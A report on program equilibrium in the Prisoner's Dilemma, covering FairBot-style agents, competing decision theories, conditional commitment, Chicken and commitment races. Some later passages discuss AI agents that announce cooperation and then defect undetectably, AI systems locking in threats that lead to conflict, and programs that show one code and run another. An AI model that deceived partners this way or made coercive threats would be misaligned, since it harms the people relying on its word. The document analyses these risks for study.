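### "Would it still cooperate if I defected?"

Ideally, a program would exploit exactly those opponents that would cooperate even if it defected. In a repeated game, it could test an opponent by defecting once and observing the response, but a program that plays a single round can't do this.

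PrudentBot instead checks how the opponent treats DefectBot, a test that Oesterheld calls "hacky". A program that defects against DefectBot's exact text and cooperates with everyone else passes the test, so PrudentBot cooperates and gets 3, when it could have defected and got 5. A FairBot with an extra line that makes it cooperate with DefectBot fails the test, so it and PrudentBot defect against each other and get 1 each instead of 3.

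Filan suggested a more direct method, in which the program searches for a proof of "if I defect, my opponent will cooperate" and defects if it finds one. Otherwise, it acts like FairBot. This program defects against CooperateBot, and at first he and Oesterheld thought that two copies of it might cooperate with each other, since copies always make the same move. Oesterheld then suspected that the incompleteness of the proof system would cause trouble.

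It does, if both searches use Peano Arithmetic. Suppose Peano Arithmetic could prove that this program cooperates with some opponent. It could then also prove "if I defect, my opponent will cooperate", because an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true. The program would find that proof and defect, so Peano Arithmetic would have proved something false. Therefore, if Peano Arithmetic is sound, it can't prove that the program cooperates with anyone. FairBot, PrudentBot and the program's own copy all defect against it.

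A program that simulates its opponent has no obvious way to show it "a version of me that defects", because changing the program's code turns it into another program. Oesterheld suggests that the question would be easier to define if programs could run each other but not read each other's code. While simulating its opponent, a program could then return "defect" for every call the opponent makes to it and see what the opponent does. CooperateBot makes no calls and would still cooperate, whereas level 1 would receive "defect" and return it.

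But this test wouldn't make it safe to exploit CooperateBot. Level 1 runs the program against CooperateBot before choosing its own move, so a program that exploits CooperateBot still loses level 1's cooperation.

### Why no program is best against every opponent

For any program X, someone can write an opponent that defects against X's exact text and cooperates with everyone else. X gets at most 1 against this opponent, while any other program that defects gets 5. Someone can also write an opponent that cooperates with only one chosen program. After a tournament with three entries per person, Filan realised that he could have submitted two such opponents to raise the score of his third program.

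These opponents react to a program's text. Barasz and colleagues show that there is still no best program when we consider only modal agents, which react to behaviour. If two modal agents ever act differently against the same modal agent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with the first of the two and defects against the second.

TrollBot cooperates with a program if it can prove that the program cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets a payoff of 3 against TrollBot, while every other program in the table of outcomes gets 1. PrudentBot also gets 1 against each level above CooperateBot in Oesterheld's series, while FairBot gets 3 against those levels.

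Some opponents don't punish anyone but are still too hard to predict. WaitFairBot resembles FairBot, but it cooperates only if an additional statement about consistency is true. The statement is true, but Peano Arithmetic can't prove it, so FairBot and PrudentBot can't prove that WaitFairBot will cooperate, and they defect. A program with stronger axioms could cooperate with some versions of WaitFairBot. Barasz and colleagues report, without giving the proof, that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails against sufficiently demanding versions.

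Whether a program is exploitable can depend on which opponents are possible. JustBot cooperates with a program if it can prove that the program cooperates with FairBot. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because they all treat it as they treat FairBot. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text can easily exploit JustBot.

Barasz and colleagues consider PrudentBot good enough in practice because they don't expect programs like TrollBot or JustBot to arise naturally. That expectation is reasonable for TrollBot, whose rule rewards a mistake. It is less obviously reasonable for level 1, which has the sensible purpose of penalizing programs that exploit CooperateBot.

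According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Danielson also treats the task as designing agents that play well against a variety of likely opponents. In a later encyclopedia article, also called *Artificial Morality*, he writes that game theory has moved the discussion in ethics from finding the best strategy to the harder task of choosing among many equilibria. He adds that simulations and experiments in this field tend to favour reciprocity and fairness over altruism.

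### What this means for CooperateBot's designer

A designer who submits CooperateBot can lose points to cooperative opponents as well as to defectors. Suppose 80% of opponents are FairBots and 20% are DefectBots. CooperateBot averages 2.4 points. If half of the FairBots' designers switch to PrudentBot, which defects against CooperateBot, CooperateBot's average drops to 1.2, only slightly more than the 1 that DefectBot would earn. The remaining FairBots still average 2.6.

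The designer also can't rely on level 1 programs for protection. They deter exploitation of CooperateBot only if other designers submit enough of them and potential exploiters take them into account. CooperateBot's owner gets 0 against PrudentBot even if PrudentBot later loses points in other matches.

If the opponent's code is available, level 1 is a better choice than CooperateBot. It runs the opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result. Like CooperateBot, it gets 3 points from CooperateBot, FairBot and its own copy, but it gets 1 instead of 0 from DefectBot, CliqueBot and PrudentBot. Two copies don't simulate each other forever, because each runs the other only against CooperateBot, which doesn't run any simulations.

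Level 1 has to run its opponent, which can take much longer than returning a fixed move. It can also be exploited by an opponent that cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against level 1. But that opponent's designer has to anticipate level 1, whereas any program that always defects exploits CooperateBot.

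## Agents that derive cooperation from their own goals

FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate when conditions set by their designers hold. An agent that derives cooperation decides using only its goals, its beliefs about the other player, and a method for comparing its two options. The main disagreement about that method is over what the agent should assume the other player would do if the agent chose differently.

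An agent that derives cooperation from its own goals doesn't have to care about the other player. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2008), humanity and a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips compete for a substance that can cure a fatal disease or become paperclips. Mutual cooperation saves two billion people and gains the machine two paperclips, while mutual defection saves one billion people and gains it one paperclip. Neither side values the other's goal, and each would do best by defecting while the other cooperates, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

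### Why a causal reasoner defects against its copy

Causal decision theory tells an agent to judge an act only by what the act causes. Suppose such an agent plays its exact copy, and the two run in separate rooms. It believes that the copy will cooperate with probability *x*. Its own move can't affect the copy's, so it uses the same *x* for both options:

- Cooperating is worth 3*x*.
- Defecting is worth 5*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + 4*x*.

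If an agent believes the other player will cooperate with probability *x*, it expects to get 1 + *x* more by defecting than by cooperating. For example, an agent that starts out inclined to cooperate might be 90% sure that its copy will too. It then values cooperating at 2.7 and defecting at 4.6, so it defects. The copy does the same calculation, and both get 1. Knowing that the other player is a copy changes *x*, but the agent defects whatever *x* is.

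The loss from mutual defection can be much larger than the gain that tempts each agent to defect. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes twins who each get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. Whatever one twin does, the other gets $1,000 more by defecting. Two causal reasoners therefore both defect, and each gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

### The symmetry argument

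Anatol Rapoport argued for cooperating in a 1966 book on two-person games. He reasoned that the game looks the same to both players, so the rational move must be the same for both. If they make the same move, both do better by cooperating than by defecting, so the rational move must be to cooperate.

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, compares reasoning about the dilemma to arithmetic. Two schoolchildren in different towns who divide 507 by 13 both get 39, although neither affects the other. If reasoning alone settles what to do in the dilemma, all rational players will reach the same answer, and each can ask which shared answer would be better. Hofstadter calls players "superrational" if they are rational, count on the others to be rational, count on the others to count on this, and so on.

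He also checks whether superrational players should randomise. If both cooperate with probability *c*, each earns 1 + 3*c* − *c*² on average, which rises steadily from 1 to 3 as *c* goes from 0 to 1, so they do best by always cooperating. But if exploiting a cooperator earned 10 instead of 5, the average would be 1 + 8*c* − 6*c*², and players would do best by cooperating two thirds of the time, for about 3.67 each.

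In 1983, Hofstadter tried the game on twenty friends, using the payoffs in this report's table as dollars. Each friend chose one move, which counted against all nineteen others. Each would have earned $57 if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected. Fourteen defected, including Robert Axelrod, and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each.

Several of the cooperators hadn't followed the symmetry argument either. One flipped a coin, and another didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector. Any one of the six would have earned $39 by defecting. These results don't refute the symmetry argument, which assumes that all the players accept it and know that the others do, but Hofstadter's players didn't meet that condition even though he had chosen people he considered very bright.

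One defector, Scott Buresh, came close to the argument. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that the others felt the same, and predicted six or seven cooperators. He then calculated that defecting would earn him about three times as much as cooperating. Hofstadter objects that Buresh expected the others to share his inclinations but didn't expect them to make the same final calculation and defect too.

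Symmetry implies that the two moves will match, but it is disputed whether this gives a player a reason to choose as if selecting both.

### Treating the move as evidence

Evidential decision theory justifies that step with the rule that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news. Cooperating is good news for an agent playing against its copy, because it means the copy is cooperating too.

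The same reasoning works for players who are similar but not identical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general formula, in which the agent estimates the other player's move separately for each move it could make itself. Suppose the other player makes the same move as the agent with probability *m*, whichever move the agent makes.

- Cooperating is worth 3*m*.
- Defecting is worth 5(1 − *m*) + *m*, or 5 − 4*m*.

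Cooperating is better if *m* is above 5/7, or about 71%. With an 80% chance of a match, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8. With a 50% chance, the agent's move provides no information about the other player's, and defecting is worth twice as much.

Evidential reasoning can go wrong by responding to correlations that have nothing to do with anyone's reasoning. In the standard example, an imaginary lesion makes people like smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is evidence of the lesion, so a simple evidential reasoner gives it up, although this can't affect whether they get cancer.

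Some evidential theorists reply that people who already feel the urge to smoke learn nothing more by smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an agent that reasons this way does badly in Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she expected the agent to leave behind another $1,000 that it can see, and nothing otherwise. The agent takes the $1,000 as well, so it usually finds the closed box empty. The philosopher David Lewis showed that playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy has the same structure, with the copy's cooperation in place of the $1,000,000.

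### Choosing the output of a shared procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent that cooperates with its copy and also smokes in the smoking lesion problem. Under their functional decision theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and chooses the output that would lead to the best outcome. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so anyone imagining a different answer on one should imagine it on the other as well. But if both calculators happen to be pink, painting one green wouldn't change the other's color.

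An agent that uses functional decision theory cooperates with its copy, because both get 3 if the function they share returns "cooperate" and 1 if it returns "defect". In the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both cancer and the urge to smoke, the lesion doesn't calculate anything about the agent's decision. The agent therefore treats its risk of cancer as the same whether or not it smokes, and it smokes.

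*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses causal diagrams to distinguish causal from functional reasoners. A causal reasoner considers changes to its action, whereas a functional reasoner considers changes to the rule that produces the action. For a functional reasoner to cooperate with its copy, the diagram must include an arrow for the logical connection between their rules as well as arrows for physical causes, because changing one agent's rule doesn't physically change the other's.

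Functional reasoning also works when agents are only partly similar. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives an example in which two agents' decisions are 80% correlated, so an agent that considers cooperating assigns an 80% chance to the other's cooperation. With the payoffs used here, a functional agent would cooperate because, like the evidential reasoner, it expects 2.4 points from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting. It defects against a causal reasoner, which defects whatever the functional agent does.

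Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, has the agent choose a policy, a plan for what to do after each possible observation. This matters when an agent moves second. Suppose the first player can predict the second player's response and cooperates only if it expects cooperation in return. Once the second player sees that the first has cooperated, it gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Causal and evidential reasoners both defect then. The first player predicts this and defects from the start, so both get 1.

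An updateless agent compares policies instead. The policy "return cooperation" earns 3 and the policy "always defect" earns 1, so the agent returns cooperation even after the first player has moved. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of functional decision theory that also chooses policies. They apply the same reasoning to a traveller dying in the desert, whom a driver will rescue only if she predicts that the traveller will pay her once they reach the city.

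### The causal theorist's reply

Causal decision theorists deny that it is rational to cooperate with a copy of oneself. The agent can't affect which move its copy makes, and it gets more by defecting in either case. Cooperators do earn more against their copies than defectors do, but on this view that only shows that some situations reward irrational agents.

Causal theorists can also explain why the agent regrets its position. Before it was copied, the agent would have committed itself to cooperate, because the copy would have inherited the commitment, causing it to cooperate too. Once the copy exists, a new commitment by the agent can no longer influence it. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal theorists, including James Joyce, accept that a rational agent may want to stop reasoning causally in future dilemmas while continuing to do so in the present one.

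Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a situation is unfair only if it rewards agents for how they decide. Their example is a predictor who pays only agents that choose the alphabetically first option because it comes first. The game against a copy is fair by this standard, because any agent that cooperates gets 3, whatever its reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a theory of rationality can be right if it advises agents to abandon that theory.

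Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of their theory, compared with causal decision theory, is that it lacks a satisfactory account of what would follow if a deterministic function returned a different output. Such a function has only one output for a given input, so a different one is logically impossible. They point out that mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow from a conjecture before they know whether it is true. But an agent also has to judge which other programs depend on the same function as it does. If it mistakes a defector for a copy of itself and cooperates, it gets 0.

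The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both positions still have committed supporters. The dispute matters less to someone who designs a program for others to read, because the choice of source code causally affects the other program's move. A designer who accepts causal decision theory can therefore have good reason to submit a program that doesn't follow it.

### A program that searches for its best provable payoff

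A program can avoid vague questions about what would happen if it acted differently by searching for proofs of "if I do this, I get that much". The following program looks for proofs of the best payoff first:

```
input: the opponent's source code X
for each payoff u in the order 5, 3, 1
    for each action a in the order cooperate, defect
        if Peano Arithmetic proves "if I play a, I get u"
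            return a
return defect
```

This version, like the idealised FairBot, has unlimited time.

Against a copy, it cooperates:

1. Both programs have the same code and receive the same input, so Peano Arithmetic proves that they make the same move.
2. It follows that "if I cooperate, I get 3" and "if I defect, I get 1" are both provable.
3. The program first looks for a way to get 5. If it found a proof that some action earns 5, it would take that action and get 3 or 1, so Peano Arithmetic would have proved something false. Assuming that Peano Arithmetic is sound, no such proof exists.
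4. The program then looks for a way to get 3, finds the proof about cooperating, and cooperates.

Against CooperateBot, the program easily proves that defecting earns 5, so it defects. Nobody wrote either decision into the code. If mutual cooperation earned 1 and mutual defection earned 3, the same program would prove that defecting earns 3 and would defect against its copy.

### Proofs about actions not taken

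The order of the search matters. If an agent cooperates, the statement "if I defect, I get 0" is true in the logical sense because the agent doesn't defect, even when defecting would have earned it 5. A proof of such a statement is called spurious.

Spurious proofs can mislead an agent that searches in a different order. Suppose an agent first looks for a proof of "if I defect, I get 0" and cooperates if it finds one. Against CooperateBot, finding the proof would make the agent cooperate, and the statement would then be true because the agent would not defect. Peano Arithmetic can prove from the code that the statement is true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem a proof exists. The agent finds it, cooperates, and gets 3 instead of the 5 it would get by defecting.

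An agent that compares the first payoff it can prove for each action may reject the better action because of a spurious proof. An agent that searches first for a proof of the best payoff avoids this, because it always takes the action that its proof is about. If Peano Arithmetic is sound, it then gets exactly the payoff it proved. It cooperates only after proving that cooperation earns 3, so no opponent can exploit it.

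This safeguard makes the program hard for other programs to trust. Like the program that Filan suggested, it defects if it can prove that defecting would exploit the opponent. As a result, neither program can be proved in Peano Arithmetic to cooperate with anyone, even when it does.

FairBot and PrudentBot need such a proof before they cooperate, so both defect against this program. It gets only 1 from each of them:

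| Payoff to | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against FairBot | against its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Payoff-searching program | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Unlike Filan's program, the payoff-searching program cooperates with its own copy, because it only has to prove what it would get by cooperating, not that its copy will cooperate.

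Its success also depends on the two programs being identical. If the other player has different payoffs, its program searches through a different list, and there is no longer an easy proof that both make the same move. The players may also disagree about which cooperative outcome is best, and a search through one player's payoffs doesn't determine what would be fair.

### Reasoning once about which disposition to have

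In his case for conditional cooperation, Gauthier compares "straightforward maximisers", who always take the act with the best expected outcome, with "constrained maximisers", who cooperate conditionally. His agent uses its own goals to decide which kind of agent to be, and then acts accordingly. This is a compromise between calculating every move and following a rule that someone else wrote. *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff, 1993) examines the argument in detail.

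If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, a constrained maximiser gets 3 from others like it and 1 from straightforward maximisers. Its average is 1 + 2*r*, where *r* is the share of constrained maximisers in the population. A straightforward maximiser always gets 1, because nobody cooperates with it, so a constrained maximiser does better on average whenever *r* is above 0.

Real agents are only partly readable, or "translucent" in Gauthier's term. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. If they don't, assume both defect. Let *q* be the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one into cooperating.

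- A constrained maximiser averages 1 + 2*p* against its own kind and 1 − *q* against straightforward maximisers. Its overall average is 1 + 2*pr* − *q*(1 − *r*).
- A straightforward maximiser averages 1 + 4*q* against constrained maximisers and gets 1 from its own kind. Its overall average is 1 + 4*qr*.

The constrained disposition pays if 2*pr* − *q*(1 − *r*) > 4*qr*, which simplifies to 2*pr* > *q*(1 + 3*r*). Dividing both sides by 2*qr* gives:

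*p*/*q* > 3/2 + 1/(2*r*)

| Share *r* of constrained maximisers | Recognition must be more likely than being fooled by a factor of |
|---|---|
| nearly 1 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 |
| 1/4 | 3.5 |
| 1/10 | 6.5 |
| 1/100 | 51.5 |

Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers and the other half are straightforward maximisers, with *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2. Constrained maximisers then average a payoff of 1.7 and straightforward maximisers 1.4. If *q* rises to 0.4, the averages become 1.6 and 1.8, so constrained maximisation is no longer the better disposition.

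The table is also relevant to an objection Mintoff discusses, that Gauthier has each agent choose a disposition as if everyone else's were fixed, although the others face the same choice. In a population made up almost entirely of straightforward maximisers, an agent that switches to constrained maximisation alone doesn't benefit unless it is almost impossible to fool. In a population of constrained maximisers, an agent does better to keep its disposition as long as *p* is more than twice *q*. Gauthier's argument therefore gives agents a reason to stay cooperative once enough others are, but it doesn't explain how the first few become cooperative.

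Constrained maximisers also face the circularity that FairBot escapes through Löb's theorem. Two of them may each wait for the other, even if they can read each other perfectly. Redefining them as agents who cooperate with constrained maximisers is circular. According to Mintoff, Richmond Campbell suggested that each should instead check whether the other would return cooperation if it moved second. An agent can check that without knowing what the other will do in the current game.

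### Whether a rational agent would reconsider

Suppose an agent has adopted Gauthier's disposition, and its partner has recognised this and cooperated. The agent can now get 5 by defecting or 3 by cooperating as it had decided to. It adopted the disposition only to get more of what it wants, so it seems to have good reason to drop it now. Mintoff points out that an argument for having a disposition isn't yet an argument for acting on it.

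One reply is that an agent that would drop the disposition at this point never had it. Hofstadter similarly argues that people who ignore a die when it goes against them never really decided to let it settle their choice. Other players who can read the agent will see that it is going to reconsider, so they will defect. The agent then gets 1 instead of 3, and never gets the chance to take 5.

This reply works well for programs with readable code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a program's conditional strategy is an algorithm that defines what kind of player the program is, rather than an intention it might later ignore. The program will reconsider only if its code makes it do so, and other programs can check whether it does.

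The reply is weaker for agents that can hide their reconsidering, or that work out each decision afresh, as language models do when they reason before choosing. Such an agent may honestly announce that it will cooperate and later decide to defect. If its partner can't predict this, the agent gets 5. In Gauthier's terms, *q* is then high, and constrained maximisers may do worse than straightforward ones. The reply shows only that reconsidering lowers an agent's payoff when others can foresee it, so reconsidering may still be rational when they can't.

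Functional decision theory offers a different answer. Each time Yudkowsky and Soares's agent acts, it works out which policy it would have chosen to commit to in advance, and follows that policy. Because it doesn't rely on an earlier decision, it can reconsider any number of times and still reach the same conclusion, provided that its partner's move depends on its policy.

### When there is nothing to gain

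Soares has warned against assuming that agents of this kind will be friendly to each other. They cooperate only when it furthers their own goals. Like Oesterheld, he notes that such an agent would defect against a rock with "cooperate" written on it.

The agent's expectations about other opponents can change this. Soares describes a population in which 10% of opponents are rocks and the other 90% cooperate only with agents that would cooperate with both them and the rocks. An agent that cooperates with everyone gets 3 in each game. An agent that exploits the rocks gets 5 from them but only 1 from everyone else, for an average of 1.4. The agent therefore cooperates with the rocks too, but only because of what the other opponents would do.

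The partner's cooperation must also depend on what the agent will actually do. A partner that can't predict this reliably may cooperate because the agent looks trustworthy. But if the agent would look just as trustworthy while planning to defect, it gains nothing by cooperating and has a reason to defect.

CooperateBot is hard-coded to cooperate even when its owner gains nothing from it, so defectors can exploit it. An agent that derives cooperation from its own goals protects its owner from this, but its partners can rely on it less. Suppose two copies of the payoff-searching program are earning 3 each, and one owner replaces their copy with CooperateBot to save computation. FairBot would cooperate with CooperateBot, but the remaining payoff-searching program proves that it can now get 5 by defecting. It defects, and the owner who made the change gets 0.

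## How commitments in code change the interaction

A player who submits a program gives up the chance to reconsider, and anyone who can read the program knows which rule it will follow. This makes cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as two CliqueBots show, but it also makes many other outcomes stable, including very unequal ones. In some games, a player can do better by committing to aggression.

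### The folk theorem

A player's threat point is the highest average payoff they can get when the other players act to keep it as low as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's threat point is 1, because the worst an opponent can do is defect, and the best reply is to defect too.

Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any combination of average payoffs that the players can reach by choosing their actions, possibly at random, and that gives each player at least their threat point. Game theorists call such results "folk theorems", after a similar one about repeated games.

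His proof uses a single program text that all the players submit. The text lists an agreed action for each player, along with the actions that the others can use to hold that player to their threat point. When a player's program runs, it:

1. checks whether every other player submitted the same text;
2. plays its owner's agreed action if they all did;
3. otherwise helps to punish the player whose text is different.

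A player who switches programs while the others keep theirs gets at most their threat point, which is no more than the agreement gives them. CliqueBot is the simplest case, with cooperation as the agreed action and defection as the punishment. No program equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma can give a player a payoff below 1, because that player could switch to DefectBot.

In Tennenholtz's version, each program makes its own random choices, which rules out some useful agreements. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2007), in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, give the example of two firms deciding whether to enter a market. A firm that enters alone earns 10, two firms that both enter earn 1 each, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. If each firm enters independently with the same probability, they can average at most 2.78 each. If a shared coin toss decided which one enters, they would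 average 5 each.

The programs can toss this coin themselves. Each player submits a random number between 0 and 1 along with the agreed plan, and the programs add the two numbers and drop any whole part. The result is random as long as either number is, so neither player can bias it. With such joint lotteries, Kalai and colleagues extend the theorem to every average that two players could reach by coordinating their actions. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* proves a version in which programs lose part of their payoff for time spent computing.

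### An unequal equilibrium

In Filan's interview, Oesterheld describes an equilibrium in which player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here:

- Player 1 gets 3 in 60% of games and 0 in the rest, for an average of 1.8.
- Player 2 gets 3 in 60% of games and 5 in the rest, for an average of 3.8.

Player 1 would like to cooperate less, but that requires submitting a different text, and player 2's program defects against any other text. Player 1 would then get at most 1, so accepting 1.8 is better. Player 2 would also get at most 1 by switching texts.

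Player 1 would accept even worse terms:

| Player 2 cooperates | Player 1's average | Player 2's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 80% of the time | 2.40 | 3.40 | 5.80 |
| 60% of the time | 1.80 | 3.80 | 5.60 |
| a third of the time | 1.00 | 4.33 | 5.33 |

If player 2 cooperated less than a third of the time, player 1 would do better with DefectBot. The players' total payoff decreases down the table because each time player 2 defects, player 2 gains less than player 1 loses. The theorem also allows agreements that are bad for both players. For example, each could cooperate 10% of the time and average 1.29.

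The players still have to choose a text. Suppose each can submit either a fair text, under which both programs always cooperate, or the unequal text with the 60% rule. If their texts differ, both defect.

| | Player 2 submits the fair text | Player 2 submits the unequal text |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 submits the fair text** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1 submits the unequal text** | 1, 1 | 1.8, 3.8 |

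Both matching pairs are equilibria. Player 1 prefers the fair one and player 2 prefers the unequal one. Player 1 still does better to accept the unequal one if there is more than a 71% chance that player 2 has submitted the unequal text. Commitments therefore make cooperation possible but do not make it fair, and player 2 gains by convincing player 1 that no other offer is coming.

### Players who don't commit

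Kalai and colleagues also let players decline to commit. They give the example of a divorce in which each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, hire a flexible one, or act alone. Tough lawyers always defect. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and defect against everyone else. The table shows what one spouse gets, ignoring the lawyers' fees.

| One spouse's choice | Other hires a flexible lawyer | Other hires a tough lawyer | Other cooperates alone | Other defects alone |
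|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Tough lawyer | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate alone | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Defect alone | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other spouse does, so both spouses can hire one and get 3 each. Hiring a lawyer is optional, but a spouse who cooperates without one gets 0 against either kind of lawyer. Two spouses who cooperate without lawyers also get 3 each, so lawyers add nothing for couples who would have cooperated anyway.

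Cooperation between programs can also harm people who rely on competition between them. For example, retailers that promise to match each other's prices can all end up charging the monopoly price.

Conditional commitments also need careful wording because they can contradict each other. If two retailers both advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other commitment rather than on the final action. For example, each advertisement could state a price and promise to undercut the competitor's stated price by $50. If both state $500, both sell at $450.

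### Committing first

So far, the players have submitted their programs at the same time. Suppose instead that player 1 submits a program first, and player 2 reads it before choosing its own.

| Player 1 commits to | Player 2's best reply | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| always cooperating | defect | 0 | 5 |
| always defecting | defect | 1 | 1 |
| copying player 2's move | cooperate | 3 | 3 |
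| cooperating 60% of the time if player 2 always cooperates, and otherwise defecting | cooperate | 3.8 | 1.8 |

Committing to cooperate unconditionally is the worst of these options for player 1, because player 2 then has no reason to cooperate, whereas a conditional rule provides one. Oesterheld points out that a program that runs its opponent's program and copies the resulting move works well for a player who moves first, although two such programs would run each other forever.

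The last row shows that player 1 can also use the first move to demand an unequal split. Player 2 accepts because refusing leads to mutual defection. By lowering the 60% to just over a third, player 1 could get almost 4.33.

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits and the other makes the best reply. Oesterheld notes that it resembles one-way transparency, as when an auctioneer publishes the algorithm that will decide who gets a broadband frequency. Traders usually keep their algorithms secret because one trader's gain is largely another's loss, so they have little to gain from cooperating.

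### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but if neither does, they crash. Swapping the two lowest payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma turns it into this game:

| | Column yields | Column holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Row holds firm** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

In Chicken, the first mover does best by committing to always hold firm. An opponent who reads the program and makes the best reply will yield, since yielding earns them 1 and crashing earns them 0, and the program gets 5. A program that always yields does worse, because the best reply is to hold firm and take 5. An unconditional commitment to be aggressive would earn only 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

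In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player loses nothing by punishing a defector, because defecting is the best reply to defection anyway. In Chicken, a player who punishes aggression by holding firm gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get by yielding. An agent that reconsiders at that point will yield, so the threat works only if the agent has committed to carrying it out.

### Commitment races

If the first player to commit wins, both have a reason to hurry. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this can lead agents to commit before they have thought enough. He is concerned with agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences. Such agents make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and give in to threats they believe.

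Suppose two players of Chicken must each decide whether to commit to holding firm without knowing whether the other has. If only one commits, the other yields. If neither commits, assume that both yield. Committing then has the same payoffs as holding firm in the table above, so the choice of whether to commit is itself a game of Chicken. In the equilibrium where both players use the same strategy, each commits two thirds of the time. They crash in 44% of games and receive an average payoff of 1.67 each, compared with 3 if neither commits.

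Kokotajlo explains that whether an agent commits "first" depends on which commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses, not necessarily on the clock. Two agents can make incompatible commitments even years apart if neither knew about the other.

Even well-meant commitments can lead to conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who makes unreasonable demands, but use slightly different definitions of a fair division. Each later sees the other's demand as bullying, and they end up at war. The Center on Long-Term Risk likewise warns in a 2026 research agenda that credible commitments could let AI systems cooperate conditionally, but could also let them lock in incompatible demands.

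One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they would all benefit from waiting and learning more, but each benefits from committing before the others do. Another objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats today. He answers that software can commit itself more easily, by changing its own code, and may have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He adds that brutal threats and destructive fights do happen among people, especially where nobody keeps order. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, and he doesn't estimate how likely they are.

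The incentive to commit early also depends on how others respond to aggression. Suppose a share *d* of opponents in Chicken yield only to players who yield, and the rest give in to anyone who holds firm. Holding firm then scores 5(1 − *d*) on average. A player who yields only to players who yield scores 3 against both groups, assuming the second group makes the best reply. Holding firm therefore does worse once *d* is above 40%. A share that high protects everyone if would-be aggressors know it before they commit, but an aggressor who committed without knowing it will still crash into those who resist.

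A waiting period before commitments become binding would let both sides see a crash coming and withdraw. Each would still prefer the other to withdraw, so they would also need a rule that lets them withdraw together.

### Whether the code can be trusted

All of these results assume that the code a player shows is the code that runs. If player 1 can show FairBot's code and then run DefectBot, player 2's program will check the wrong code, cooperate, and get 0. This can happen even if player 2 runs FairBot, because FairBot's guarantee against exploitation covers only the program it has checked.

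Suppose player 2 uses FairBot and detects such a switch with probability *v*, in which case its program defects. A cheater averages 5(1 − *v*) + *v*, or 5 − 4*v*, compared with 3 for an honest player. Cheating therefore gives a higher average unless player 2 detects at least half of the switches. If the reward for exploiting a cooperator were larger, player 2 would need to detect a larger share of switches to deter cheating.

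In Tennenholtz's set-up, the same computer compares the programs and runs them, so the players can't show one text and run another. But he notes that this computer may not have the authority to carry out the moves the programs choose. If it doesn't, a player whose program returns "cooperate" could still defect.

The players must also be unable to change their programs after the other side has relied on them. This requirement weakens Kokotajlo's argument that software can commit itself easily. An agent that can write a commitment into its code may also be able to delete it, so other agents need evidence that something prevents this. They might trust a commitment more if a third party held the only copy of the running program.

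### When changes go unnoticed

In a model by Duclaux and colleagues, a program receives a belief about its opponent, which is a list of programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. The opponent's actual program determines the belief, but different programs may produce the same one, so the belief doesn't necessarily reveal the opponent's code.

A player has "undetectable deviations" if they can replace any program of theirs with one that produces the same belief in the opponent but plays whichever action they like. By the theorem, if both players can do this, the program equilibria without randomness have exactly the same outcomes as those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

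The proof is short. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium and player 2's program plays some action *b*.

1. Player 1 replaces their program with one that looks the same but plays the best reply to *b*.
2. Player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it still plays *b*.
3. Player 1 now gets the highest payoff available against *b*. Since the original pair was an equilibrium, player 1 must already have been getting that much.
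4. The same applies to player 2, so the two actions form a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game.

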